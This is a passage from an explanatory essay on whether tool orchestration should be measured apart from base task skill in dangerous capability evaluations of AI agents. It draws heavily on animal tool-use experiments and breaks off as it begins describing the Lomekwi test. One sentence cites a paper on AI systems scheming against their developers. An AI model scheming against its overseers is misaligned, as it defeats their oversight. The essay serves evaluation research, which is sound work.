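# Tool orchestration as a separate capability, and how dangerous capability evaluations treat it

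## What is tool orchestration, and why might it be measured separately?

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act, for example by searching the web, running programs, changing files or sending messages. A tool is anything outside the model that it can call or run to get information or change something, such as a search engine, a program or another model. Tool orchestration means selecting, chaining and building tools to reach a goal. A model that fails at a task unaided can sometimes complete it by running the right programs in the right order. This skill therefore matters to people who test what a model can do, including whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. Agent tests usually give one score for the model and its tools together, but some researchers would like to measure their contributions separately.

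An office task illustrates the parts of tool orchestration. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, an engineering post from November 2025, describes a user who asks an agent to download a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a customer's record in Salesforce, a sales database. The agent may have access to hundreds or thousands of tools, but it needs only two. Tool selection is deciding whether the task needs a tool, and which one. In one setup from the post, the agent lists a directory of available services and opens only the two files that explain how to fetch a document and how to update a record.

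Tool chaining is using several tools in an order where later steps depend on earlier results. Here the agent must get the transcript before attaching it. If the model calls the tools one at a time, the whole transcript passes through it twice. For a two-hour meeting, that could mean an extra 50,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes), and the model may make mistakes in copying. If it instead writes a short program to move the text from one service to the other, it doesn't have to copy the text itself. Tool building is making a new tool. The post treats this separately and describes how an agent can save working code as a function and call it again later, so that next week's errand takes one step.

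This errand requires almost no base task skill, which is how well a model does a task without tools. The model cannot fetch the file without tools, and moving a file takes no understanding of sales. If the user also wants a summary of the customer's objections, base task skill matters more, because a model could write that summary, well or badly, from pasted text alone. Attaching a poor summary is a different failure from writing a good one and never finding the tool to attach it.

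### What counts as a tool

Animal researchers have argued over the word "tool" for decades, and they usually refer to a 2011 definition by Shumaker, Walkup and Beck. Under that definition, an animal uses a tool when it employs an external object to alter another object, another organism or its own body more efficiently. The animal must also hold and handle the object before or during use, and be responsible for orienting it properly.

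Dani and Ramsey (2025), in *Tool Use Beyond Humans*, collect cases that this definition handles badly. A gorilla that checks the depth of a stream with a stick learns something but alters nothing. Hunting with a bow counts as tool use, but hunting with a rifle does not, because the shooter never handles the bullet directly. They also report the more basic complaint that the category is so mixed that knowing an animal uses tools tells us little about its mind or ecology. They propose keeping the category but dividing it into four types, based on whether the animal keeps hold of the object or lets it go, and whether the object works mechanically or by changing the flow of information.

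*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool for language models as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model. The model uses the tool by writing the call and its arguments. The paper takes the requirement that a tool be external from the animal literature. The animal literature's requirement about holding and orienting a tool has no obvious equivalent, though writing correct arguments is perhaps the closest. The paper sorts tools into those that perceive (a clock), those that act (a function that posts to a website) and those that compute (a calculator). A search engine does two of these at once. The gorilla's stick is an awkward case for animal researchers but an ordinary one here, because agents so often use tools to find things out.

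The definition is also hard to apply to throwaway code. If a model writes ten lines of Python to sort a table, runs them and discards them, the Python interpreter is clearly a tool, but the ten lines look more like its input, as a query is the input to a search engine. If the model saves the lines under a name and calls them again on new data, they fit Wang and colleagues' definition. Reuse is therefore a workable test for tool building, but an imperfect one, because a long throwaway program can take far more skill than a short saved one. Wang and colleagues also note that what counts as a tool depends on which actions are treated as basic to the model. A programming language's built-in functions are tools for a bare model, but for a model that routinely writes Python, only imported libraries and purpose-made functions are. Two testers who assume different basic actions will therefore count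 different tools in the same run.

Another model can also be a tool. Wang and colleagues allow a neural network behind the interface, and there is a loose precedent in the animal literature, where the 2011 definition counts a macaque as using a tool when it holds up an infant to fend off an attacker. Using a model as a tool makes it harder to assign credit, because an agent that passes a chemistry question to a model with better chemistry may return the right answer while knowing little chemistry. The agent deserves credit for choosing the right model to call, but the chemistry in the answer is the other model's base task skill.

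### The agent loop and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works, and most agents follow the same pattern. The software puts the user's request, the instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. The software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. The model only produces text, and the software carries out any actions that text requests.

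That software is the harness. It surrounds the model, gives it tools, memory and instructions, and runs its actions. Many people call it a scaffold. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some researchers use "scaffold" only for what a developer assembles beforehand and "harness" for what runs it, but finds that the two overlap in practice.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, give the model's side of this a formal statement. At each step $t$ the model takes an action $a_t$, which is either a tool call $(d_t, u_t)$, meaning a tool $d_t$ from a fixed inventory with arguments $u_t$, or a decision to finish with answer $y$. It draws the action from a policy

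$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, m_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history of calls and results so far, $m_t$ is the model's memory and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The aim is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{task}} - \lambda \cdot \text{Cost}\big],$$

the expected reward for the task minus the cost of getting there in calls, time, fees or risk, with $\lambda$ setting how much cost matters. Two features of this are worth noticing. The inventory is fixed, so tool building falls outside the formula, and Xu and colleagues treat expanding the toolset as a separate matter. And a single policy does everything. The same $\pi_\theta$ picks the tool, writes the arguments and composes the answer, and no term in the formula stands for orchestration as opposed to the rest.

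Other sources use the terms even more loosely. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, use "tool use" for single calls and classify sequences of tools as planning. Engineers often use "orchestration" for something the software does. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026), for example, lists "orchestration logic" as a component of the harness, meaning the control flow that starts helper agents and routes work between models. The distinction matters because if a harness always runs the tests after the model edits a program, the agent chains two tools correctly without the model deciding to. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) addresses this by sorting the steps of a run into those the model initiated, those a prompt told it to take and those the system performed by itself.

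An agent's score therefore measures the model and its harness together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, which solved 45.9% of the problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro under a standardized harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's own. The choice of harness can matter less than the choice of model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, where scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model and 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness, though mostly from single runs. The paper's own tests also found that the same change of harness can raise one model's score and lower another's, so scores can't all be corrected by a fixed amount.

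### Elicitation, propensity and thresholds

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could enable or cause severe harm, for example in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Developers compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which their safety policy requires new safeguards. If the test understates the model's ability, developers may not add those safeguards when they are needed.

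Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance in a test. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explained in a set of example guidelines that users, thieves or a lab's own employees may later give the model better prompts, further training or better tools, so testing it exactly as it stands can miss what it will soon be able to do. METR divides failures into three types. Spurious failures are easy to fix, and the tester should repair them. Real failures should stay in the score if efforts to fix them beforehand fail. The third type is "tradeoffs", where a fix for one task might do harm on another, and the tester can choose how to treat them. Orchestration failures can fall under more than one type. If an agent sticks to a few of its tools when they suit the task poorly, the failure is spurious. If it uses a tool in one place and neglects it in another where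 it would have helped, the failure is a tradeoff. A tester following the scheme may therefore repair a lapse in orchestration and count the run as a success, and the final score will then reflect better orchestration than the tested agent showed. METR called its recommendations reasoned guesses and had not confirmed that the types of failure are natural groups.

Propensity is how likely a model is to do something unprompted, as opposed to whether it can. A model may know how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon and still refrain, in the example of *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026). Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. For a capability, more is always better. The chance of success on a task of difficulty $b$ is

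$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is now the model's level of ability, $a$ sets how sharply the odds change and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A propensity can be too weak or too strong, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

$$P \propto \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big).$$

Success is likely only when the strength of the tendency, $\theta$, lies between the limits $b_l$ and $b_u$. For example, a bettor loses money by being too cautious to take a good bet or not cautious enough to refuse a bad one.

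Tool selection seems to be partly a capability and partly a propensity. METR's list of failures includes looking up information the model already has and failing to look up information it lacks. This is the hump-shaped pattern of a propensity, in which performance falls if the model is too inclined to use tools or not inclined enough. A low selection score might therefore reflect a habit that one line in the prompt could change, rather than a limit on ability.

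### Three separate claims

Someone who argues for measuring orchestration separately may mean any of these:

1. Orchestration is conceptually distinct from base task skill. One can describe either without describing the other.
2. Orchestration varies independently in practice. Some real models are better at it than their other abilities would lead one to expect, and some are worse.
3. Measuring it separately would improve decisions about risk. The people who set safeguards would choose better if they had the extra number.

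*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) observes that a tool's description specifies what the tool can do but not when to use it. For example, a search tool includes no guidance on when searching is better than relying on memory. Wang and colleagues note that scoring tool choice separately helps distinguish picking the wrong tool from misusing the right one.

The two abilities could be distinct and still be closely correlated across models, as height and arm span are across people. The same network picks the tools and does the rest of the work, and the same training may improve both. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest reading tool selection scores as a measure of planning, which a test without any tools might measure just as well. Only results from many models can show how closely the two abilities are correlated.

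Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' work on propensities is a fair model of the evidence needed to justify measuring orchestration separately. They took six families of models, pushed their propensities in both directions, estimated the shift on one benchmark, and used it to predict behavior on held-out tasks. Propensity and capability together predicted behavior better than either did alone. An orchestration score should likewise improve predictions on held-out tasks when added to a score for base task skill. They also wrote easy questions so that wrong answers would reflect inclination rather than inability. A similar test of orchestration would use tasks whose steps are each easy for the model but hard to put together.

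Even a well-defined category may predict little about performance. Dani and Ramsey cite an experiment in which tool-using woodpecker finches did no better on physical problems than finches that do not use tools, although the problems resembled their natural tool use. Skill at selecting, chaining or building might likewise not predict skill at the other two, and a single orchestration score would then average different abilities.

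Suppose, though, that orchestration does vary independently. It still would not follow that anyone should decide differently. Take an invented case: a policy demands new safeguards at 50% on a cyberattack test, and two models both score 60% with the best available tools. Without tools one scores 55% and the other 20%. Both need the safeguards, and the breakdown changes nothing. (Nor does the second model's 40-point rise prove that it orchestrates well, since the tools might be so good that any model would gain as much.)

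The breakdown matters when the tools may change after the test. METR proposed adding a safety margin to test results because later improvements can unlock abilities that the test missed. A model with strong base task skill but weak orchestration might need only a harness that orchestrates for it to show such abilities, while a model that lacks the underlying knowledge might gain nothing from the same harness. If separate scores could tell these models apart in advance, they would help set the margin, but that forecasting claim would need its own evidence.

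Measuring tool orchestration separately could be useful even if it is not independent of general ability. If the models that rank highest in general ability always ranked highest in orchestration too, a developer deciding whether to withhold a particular tool would still need to know how much that tool adds, which a ranking of models doesn't show.

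## How do animal researchers tell tool skill from general problem solving?

Animal researchers have faced a version of this problem for about a century, with subjects that cannot explain what they are doing. A crow that pulls meat out of a hole with a stick may understand something about sticks and holes, or it may be a generally clever bird that would do as well on a puzzle without a stick. It may also understand very little. It could have poked at things until something worked (trial and error), or followed a visible cue it had linked with food without knowing why the cue mattered (learned association). Or its species may have evolved a habit of pushing sticks into holes, much as other birds evolved to build nests (an inherited routine).

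Each of these explanations predicts particular mistakes, so researchers design controls that could expose them. A bird that works by trial and error should fail at first and probe useless objects as often as useful ones. A bird that follows a cue should fail when the cue stays the same but its meaning changes. Inherited routines are harder to detect. Researchers usually test for them by raising animals away from any that use tools and seeing whether the behavior still appears. New Caledonian crows, Hawaiian ʻalalā crows and Galápagos woodpecker finches all develop basic stick use when raised this way, according to the review *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*. For these species, poking a stick into a hole is poor evidence of reasoning, so researchers have to set tasks that the habit alone won't solve.

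### Selecting a tool

Suppose a crow picks the longest of several sticks to reach food deep in a tube. It may have judged the distance, or it may just prefer long sticks. Experimenters can tell which only by changing what the task requires. *Great apes select tools on the basis of their rigidity* (2010) reports experiments that varied whether the task required a stiff or flexible tool. Apes picked suitable tools from an unfamiliar set after seeing very little of how the tools behaved, which left them little room for trial and error. When the researchers switched to a task that required a flexible tool, the apes switched too, which they would not have done if they had a fixed preference for stiff tools.

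An animal can choose the right tool because of a built-in bias in what it notices. *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (Seed, Hanus and Call, 2011) describes infant cotton-top tamarins, small monkeys with little experience of tools, that attended to a tool's size and shape but not to its color or texture. This might be early understanding, or evolution might have directed tamarins' attention to the features that usually matter, in which case they would pick the right tool without knowing why it works.

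### The trap-tube and its transfer tests

The best-known test of whether an animal understands what its tool is doing is the trap-tube, which Visalberghi and Limongelli introduced in 1994. A transparent horizontal tube has a hole in the middle with a trap underneath, and food sits next to the hole. The animal has to push the food out with a stick. If it pushes from the wrong end, the food drops into the trap.

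Few animals solved the trap-tube task. In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Flexible Tool Use in Great Apes*, Völter and Call (2014) report that one of four capuchin monkeys succeeded in the original study, and two of five and three of seven chimpanzees in later ones, after 50 to 200 trials. The successful capuchin turned out to be ignoring the trap. Its rule was to put the stick into whichever end of the tube was farther from the food.

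To check for learned association, researchers turned the tube over, so that the trap sat on top and could not catch anything. They expected an animal that understood traps to stop avoiding it. Many successful animals kept avoiding it, and researchers concluded that they had only learned a rule. That conclusion was premature, because an animal that understood the trap was harmless could get the food either way and had no reason to change. Human adults also tend to avoid the inverted trap, as Völter and Call note. The opposite result is also hard to interpret. An animal that starts pushing at random may have understood that the trap is harmless, or may have lost the cue it was following.

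A 2006 experiment with rooks, described in detail in a review by Seed, Hanus and Call, avoided both difficulties. The tube had two traps. A black disc sealed the bottom of one, so food that fell in stayed there. The other was harmless, either because its disc was at the top and the food slid across, or because it had no disc and the food fell straight through to the bird. Seven of eight rooks learned to avoid the working trap in 30 to 140 trials, and they had no trouble switching from one design to the other. They could still have been following a rule to avoid black discs at the bottom.

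The experimenters then built tubes that contained only the two harmless traps and changed the surroundings so that one of them would make the bird lose its food. When they plugged both ends of the tube, the food could come out only by falling through, so the rook had to pull away from the disc. When they lowered the tube onto the shelf, food that fell through was out of reach, so the rook had to pull toward the disc. The rook saw the same disc both times but had to respond in opposite ways, so no fixed rule about discs could solve both tasks. Six of the seven rooks performed at chance, and one solved both tasks.

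One chimpanzee later passed an equivalent pair of tests. Three of six New Caledonian crows learned the two-trap tube and then coped with a trap set into a table, which looked quite different. One rook's success is enough to show that a rook can solve the problem without an arbitrary cue of this kind. The results of the other six rooks are harder to interpret, because those birds may have lacked the knowledge or may have needed more than the 20 trials they got on each task.

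Seed, Hanus and Call also describe a control that tests whether animals merely learn which sight goes with food. If they do, a made-up cue should serve them as well as an equally reliable real one. Researchers let six chimpanzees and six bonobos choose between two strings with food at the far end, one whole and one with a gap in the middle. Eight of the twelve apes learned to pull the whole string. In another version, a lid hid the middle of the strings, and the researchers stuck a whole piece of string and a broken one on top of the lid, directly above the real ones. The scene looked almost the same and the cue was just as reliable, but none of the twelve solved it in 100 trials.

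Children behave similarly. All eight 3½-year-olds succeeded on a box with visible traps, but only half of the 6½-year-olds succeeded when a cover hid the traps and stickers marked where they were. These results count against the idea that the apes and children were linking any convenient pattern with a reward. They are weaker evidence against an inborn tendency to notice real gaps and barriers, because that tendency wouldn't help with stickers either.

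### When the tool hides the understanding

In most trap tasks, an animal has to know what the trap does and use a stick to steer food around it. An animal that lacks either ability can fail, and researchers can't tell from the score which one it lacked.

In *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed*, Seed, Call and colleagues (2009) gave eight chimpanzees a trap box that they could work with their fingers instead of a stick. Its openings were wide enough for a finger but too narrow for the food. All eight learned to avoid the trap, in 40 to 100 trials. In several earlier studies with tools, only one or two animals had learned to do so.

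They then gave 15 chimpanzees a new trap task. Seven had experience with the earlier box and eight had none, and about half of each group used a tool while the rest used their fingers. Experience significantly improved performance, and using a tool significantly reduced it. Völter and Call point out that the result for the inexperienced group is weak, though, because only one of the eight solved the task (with its fingers), which left little room for a tool to lower performance.

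How apes have to use the tool also affects their performance. In the usual trap-table task, two rakes are already in position and the ape pulls one. Chimpanzees did no better than chance in their first ten trials. In *Task constraints mask great apes' ability to solve the trap-table task*, Girndt, Meier and Call gave chimpanzees a single rake to place themselves, and 80% raked from the correct side on the first trial. In *How great apes perform on a modified trap-tube task*, Mulcahy and Call widened the tube so that apes could rake the food toward themselves, which nine of ten preferred to pushing it away. Three learned to avoid the trap, faster than apes in earlier studies, and all three stopped avoiding it when it was upside down.

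Völter and Call compared fingers and sticks more carefully in their own experiment. They built an upright maze with three levels. An ape moved a food pellet left or right along each level until it dropped through a gap to the next, and yellow blocks closed some of the gaps. Eleven apes used their fingers through slits in the front. For ten others, the slits were narrower, so they had to use a stick. The apes were chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, and all were new to the maze.

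An ape that moved the pellet at random would get it out on the first attempt in 25% of layouts. Apes that used their fingers succeeded in 41.5%, and apes that used sticks in 29.2%, which was not reliably better than chance. A further group of eleven apes used their fingers but saw only colored panels marking the blocks, and succeeded in 24.2%. So the apes with sticks, which could see the blocks, did about as badly on this measure as the apes that saw only the panels.

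Völter and Call attribute the apes' difficulty with sticks to limited attention. An ape using its finger has to watch the pellet and the blocks. With a stick, it also has to track how the far end moves the pellet, and it may stop noticing the blocks. Two other explanations were that sticks are clumsy or that using one takes up the ability to plan ahead. To test these, Völter and Call gave sticks to the seven apes that had done well with their fingers and were by now experts at the maze. The apes solved 77.4% of layouts at the first attempt with a stick and 81.5% with fingers, not a significant difference. If clumsiness were the problem, the experts should have done worse with sticks too. The stick also had no greater effect on layouts that required more planning than on the others.

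The stick therefore seems to interfere with learning what the blocks do, and much less with using that knowledge afterward. I would be cautious about the sizes of these effects.

The seven experts were the apes that had done best at the start. In the first experiment, the stick's overall effect on first-attempt success fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), but the effect was clear in the apes' first moves and in layouts where the pellet never had to change direction.

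The chimpanzee Annett fits the attention account well. She was the animal that had passed the transfer tests in Seed and colleagues' 2009 experiment, and one of only two newcomers to learn the maze with a stick. Völter and Call suggest that she could give more attention to the stick because she already knew about traps.

### Using one tool to get another

In a metatool task, the animal counterpart of tool chaining, an animal must use one tool to obtain another. It cannot get the food by reaching for it with the stick it has at the start, though that is the obvious thing to try.

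Taylor, Hunt and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Metatool Use by New Caledonian Crows*, tested seven wild crows caught on the island of Maré. Meat lay 15 cm deep in a hole. Two barred boxes stood 1.75 m away, one holding an 18 cm stick and the other a stone, both beyond the reach of a crow's bill. In front of the boxes lay a 5 cm stick, too short to reach the meat. The crow had to use the short stick to pull out the long one, then carry the long one to the hole and extract the meat. Four of the seven did so on their first trial, and the others first succeeded on trials 5, 19 and 23.

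Researchers included the stone to test whether the crows were using trial and error. All seven crows first probed the box containing the long stick. If each had picked a box at random, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 128. Only one crow probed the box containing the stone, and it did so once, several trials after it had solved the task.

In a second experiment, the researchers swapped the two sticks. The long one now lay in the open, so a crow could take it straight to the meat. All six crows began by poking the long stick into the box anyway, but they soon stopped, and none of them carried the short stick to the hole. Taylor and colleagues attributed the poking to habit and took the quick correction as a sign of causal understanding. They concluded that the crows had reasoned by analogy that if a stick can fetch food that is out of reach, it can also fetch a stick that is out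 of reach. The initial mistake is hard to reconcile with this interpretation, because a bird that knew why it was fetching a long stick had no reason to look for one while holding it.

Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, raised two further objections. Crows may simply find sticks more interesting than stones. They had also practiced the parts of the task beforehand. Each bird had used the long stick to get meat, had pulled a protruding long stick out of its box, and had found over ten trials that the short stick would not reach. It might have run these learned pieces together without any plan, a process that psychologists call behavioral chaining. (This is one theory of how an animal comes to chain tools, not another name for tool chaining.)

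Pigeons can solve a new problem by chaining behaviors they learned separately. Epstein and colleagues trained some pigeons to push a box toward a green spot and, in separate sessions, to climb on a fixed box and peck at a picture of a banana. When the box was away from the banana and there was no green spot, these pigeons pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked. Pigeons that had learned only one of the parts never solved the problem.

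To see whether crows needed this kind of training, Wimpenny and colleagues gave six captive birds a table with a short stick on it, a tube containing food, and four more tubes containing longer sticks. The hardest version required three tools in sequence. Three of the crows had practiced taking sticks out of the tubes with their beaks, and three had seen only empty tubes. On their first relevant trials, all the practiced birds used one tool to get another. The unpracticed birds never got food that way in the initial trials, although they readily used a stick to get food within its reach. One of them learned to do it later, and another never did in 77 extra trials.

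The unpracticed crows knew that sticks could fetch food but did not extend the idea to fetching other sticks, which counts against reasoning by analogy. The researchers acknowledge that birds that had only found the tubes empty may instead have learned to ignore them.

In a second experiment, three crows first found food and stones within reach in a new wire frame, so they had a reason to look inside it, but they never found a tool there. All three probed for tools on their first trial. Corbeau, who had not taken part in the first experiment, pulled out a tool on that trial, which is hard to explain by behavioral chaining. All three later solved the three-tool version at least some of the time. Between the first and second blocks of trials, Corbeau's success rate rose from 30% to 69%, Pierre's from 70% to 100% and Uék's from 40% to 62%.

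The researchers also tested whether the crows knew which stick they needed. The frame held sticks of 10, 15, 20 and 25 cm. If a bird chose at random, the first of these it tried on the food would average 17.5 cm, or 15 cm in the three-tool version, where the longest stick was initially out of reach. A bird that preferred long sticks would exceed these averages however deep the food was, while a bird that judged the distance would exceed them only when the food was deep. The three birds showed different patterns, which an average across them would have hidden. Uék seemed to prefer long sticks regardless of depth. Pierre came closest to choosing by need. Corbeau's choices looked random until the last block, when he had apparently learned.

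When the researchers later moved the sticks within beak range, the same crows chose longer and more suitable ones. Having to use one tool to get another may have made the crows worse at choosing tools. But these trials came last, so practice could also explain the improvement.

Another control left out the food. A crow that fetches tools in order to eat should leave them alone when there is nothing to eat. In the first experiment, Uék fetched tools on every trial without food and poked them into the empty tube. In the second, the birds probed the empty frame less often than when it held food, but each did so at least once, and Uék often carried her sticks to other parts of the aviary. Crows apparently like getting hold of sticks, which may partly explain behavior that looks planned.

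Wimpenny and colleagues found no firm evidence of analogical reasoning or humanlike planning, but they thought it equally premature to say that crows lack either. The formal scores also leave out some of what the birds did. In two of the three-tool trials, Pierre couldn't get a stick out with the one provided, so he left the room and came back with a longer twig. He used the twig to fetch the longest stick, then used that stick to get the food. Because he had solved the problem with two tools instead of three, the trials did not count as three-tool successes.

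Later experiments tested planning more directly by preventing the crows from seeing every stage of the task at once. In one condition of *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, a crow had to use a stick to get a stone and then use the stone to release food. A second stick, in another tube, was useless for this. The crow could not see the food apparatus while choosing, so it could not just react to what was in front of it. The researchers concluded that the crows had kept the hidden parts of the problem in mind. Success in this condition is stronger evidence of planning than success with everything in view, although it doesn't necessarily involve the reasoning by analogy that the 2007 experiment was meant to show.

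### Making a tool

In 2002, Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik reported that a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty had bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube. She did it again on most of the later trials. Wild New Caledonian crows don't find garden wire in their forests, and nobody had trained Betty to bend it, so many people thought she had invented the tool because she understood how hooks work.

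Field evidence later weakened that reading. In *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (2016), Rutz and colleagues drew on field experiments showing that wild crows naturally bend their plant-stem tools. Betty was born in the wild, so she may have arrived with the habit and applied it to a new material. She may still have understood hooks, but an inherited or previously learned routine could also explain the bending.

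Rooks are a useful comparison because they do not appear to use tools in the wild. Bird and Emery (2009) found that captive rooks also bent wire into hooks to lift a bucket. An evolved tool-use routine cannot easily explain this, so the rooks are better evidence of flexible problem solving than Betty is. Bird and Emery also gave rooks a metatool task, in which the birds dropped a large stone into a container to release a small stone that would get them food. Wimpenny and colleagues considered its control better than the one in the 2007 crow experiment because the rooks chose between two stones that had both earned them food before. However, the same choice was always correct, so the birds might have learned to make it.

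Von Bayern and colleagues (2018) tested eight New Caledonian crows on a task less like what crows do in the wild. They gave the crows pieces that were each too short to reach food but could be fitted together. Four crows joined two pieces without training, and whether they did so depended on where the food was, which suggests they were not just playing. One made tools of three and four pieces.

Making a tool can be much harder than recognizing a good one. Beck and colleagues showed this with children in *Making tools isn't child's play* (2011), using a bucket in a tube like Betty's. Children aged four to seven chose a hooked tool over a straight one, but children aged three to five consistently failed to make a hook when they had only straight material. Letting them handle the materials beforehand did not help. Even the youngest could make a hook after watching an adult, so they were able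 to shape and use one but rarely thought of making it themselves.

This is a dissociation (one ability can be high while another is low) between two parts of tool skill, selecting tools and building them. A score for choosing tools would have badly overestimated these children's ability to invent them. The difficulty of invention evidently depends on what has to be invented, however, because children can invent some things early. *Young children spontaneously invent three different types of associative tool use behaviour* describes young children finding solutions to tool problems without a demonstration, in tasks that include a version of the crows' stick problem with a sticker as the prize.

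### Does tool skill vary separately from other abilities?

Dissociations between versions of a task show that tool use places its own demands on animals. They don't show that animals who are good with tools are good at little else, or that tool users understand objects better than other animals do. Researchers have to compare individuals or species across several kinds of test to find out whether either is true.

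Teschke, Wascher and colleagues (2013), in *Did tool-use evolve with enhanced physical cognitive abilities?*, compared two tool-using birds with close relatives that do not normally use tools. They expected the tool users to do better on a physical problem but no better on tests of general learning. New Caledonian crows showed this advantage over carrion crows, but woodpecker finches did not show it over small tree finches. The review *Tool use as adaptation* reports the researchers' suggestion that the difference might be explained by the crows' more varied and complex tool use. This is possible, but the explanation was proposed after the results were known, and the study compared only two pairs of species. New Caledonian crows and carrion crows also differ in many ways besides tool use.

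Comparing birds of one species avoids some of that trouble. Among the woodpecker finches that Dani and Ramsey mention, tool users did no better than non-users. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reports that the birds' tasks needed no tool and included a movable perch that released food and a box with a lid. In a comparison across species cited in *Transfer of physical understanding in a non-tool-using parrot*, vervet monkeys, which do not regularly use tools in the wild, even outperformed chimpanzees on a trap-table task. Taylor and Gray (2014) reviewed tool-making apes and crows in *Is there a link between the crafting of tools and the evolution of cognition?* and called the evidence that tool makers have better physical cognition "at best equivocal". They asked for larger samples and new experimental designs.

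If tool use does not bring a special understanding of objects, it might instead draw on general intelligence. *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (Reader, Hager and Laland, 2011) examined this using published reports of tool use, innovation, social learning, tactical deception and extractive foraging (getting at hidden or enclosed food) in 62 primate species. After the researchers adjusted for possible distortions, such as some species being studied more than others, all five measures rose and fell together. The pattern fitted well with a single general factor, meaning one underlying ability that statistically accounts for much of the variation across the measures. Species that scored high on this factor also tended to have larger brains and do better in laboratory learning tests.

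This is the best evidence here against treating tool skill as wholly separate, but it compares species rather than individuals. Chimpanzees may exceed lemurs in both tool use and deception even if the chimpanzees best with tools are no better than other chimpanzees at deceiving. Reports of tool use also measure how often people have seen a species use tools, not how skillfully it uses them. The link with laboratory learning makes it less likely that the factor reflects only habits or opportunities, though it does not isolate tool skill.

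A little evidence comes from comparing how individual apes did on different tasks. In an experiment described in Seed and colleagues' 2011 review, apes watched an experimenter drag two cups across a platform, one over an open hole and the other over a covered one, and had to work out which cup still had food under it. Apes that did well at this tended to do well on some of the trap tasks too. The cup task involved no tool, so some common understanding, or just better attention, probably contributed to both. Tool use could still add a separate difficulty, because an ape can owe much of its score to a general understanding of holes and still lose points because it has to hold a stick.

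Another weakness of comparing tool-using with non-tool-using species is that an animal may be able to use tools but never do so. Haslam and Desmond (2026), in *Why Don't All Animals Use Tools?*, argue that nearly all animals can use tools, but that their bodies, senses and social lives often prevent it, and that chance plays a part. They consider quick feedback critical, since an animal is more likely to take up a tool if it can immediately see or feel what the tool is doing. On their account, tool use depends on continuing support from the surroundings and is not a fixed trait. This would help explain why animals use tools in captivity and why only some groups in the same area adopt them. They define a tool broadly, as an object that enables an animal to do something, which makes it easier to conclude that nearly every animal could use one.

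Capable species may go unnoticed however tool use is defined. Giri and Garcia‐Pelegrin (2025), in *Opportunistic Tool Use by Two Unexpected Corvid Species*, report that Sunda crows at Singapore Zoo used a hooked stick to get food out of containers in December 2023. No one had documented tool use in the species before, so a researcher comparing tool-using and non-tool-using crows a year earlier would have put Sunda crows in the second group.

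## Can these methods be used on AI agents?

Animal researchers use controls because it is easy to credit an unfamiliar subject with abilities it lacks, or to miss abilities it has. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, argue that people who give psychological tests to AI systems run the same two risks. Researchers in comparative cognition, the study of how animals learn and solve problems, have had a century to develop remedies.

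Their example of a missed ability comes from dogs. Tests now suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects, but researchers had concluded that they couldn't because they did badly on one kind of test. Researchers hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. The dogs were bad at finding the reward because the container distracted them and they followed it instead.

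Something similar happens when language models add large numbers. A model reads text in chunks, so it may take "100" as a single symbol but split a longer number in an awkward place. The version of *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* published in Nature Reviews Psychology notes that making a model split numbers from right to left can greatly improve its addition. A tester who saw only the wrong answers would have blamed the model's arithmetic instead of the way it split the numbers.

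Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s, is the standard warning against the opposite mistake, which is crediting a subject with an ability it lacks. He seemed to answer sums by tapping his hoof, but his owner was unknowingly cueing him. Voudouris and colleagues compare him to neural networks that recognize objects in photographs, sometimes more accurately than people do. These networks rely mostly on textures and other superficial patterns, so their accuracy can collapse when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice.

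In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) use attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language as a cautionary tale. Many researchers believed the animals were forming sentences. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange between the chimpanzee Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. He also asked whether Nim was simply producing signs until a treat arrived, a mundane explanation that most of the field had never tested. Their paper is about whether AI systems scheme against their developers, but tests of tool skill also need to rule out mundane explanations. An agent that finds the right tool may have followed a hint in the prompt or met the task in training, and an agent that ignores a tool may not have needed it.

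### Splitting tool discovery into parts

*Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) tests whether a language model agent will build a useful tool without being told to. The test is based on the distinction between using a tool and inventing one, which comes from research on children, animals and people with brain injuries.

They follow an agent through three events in one attempt at a task, which they call an episode. The agent may *hold* the parts that the tool requires, *build* the tool, and *win* by finishing the task within a limited number of actions. They then define four probabilities:

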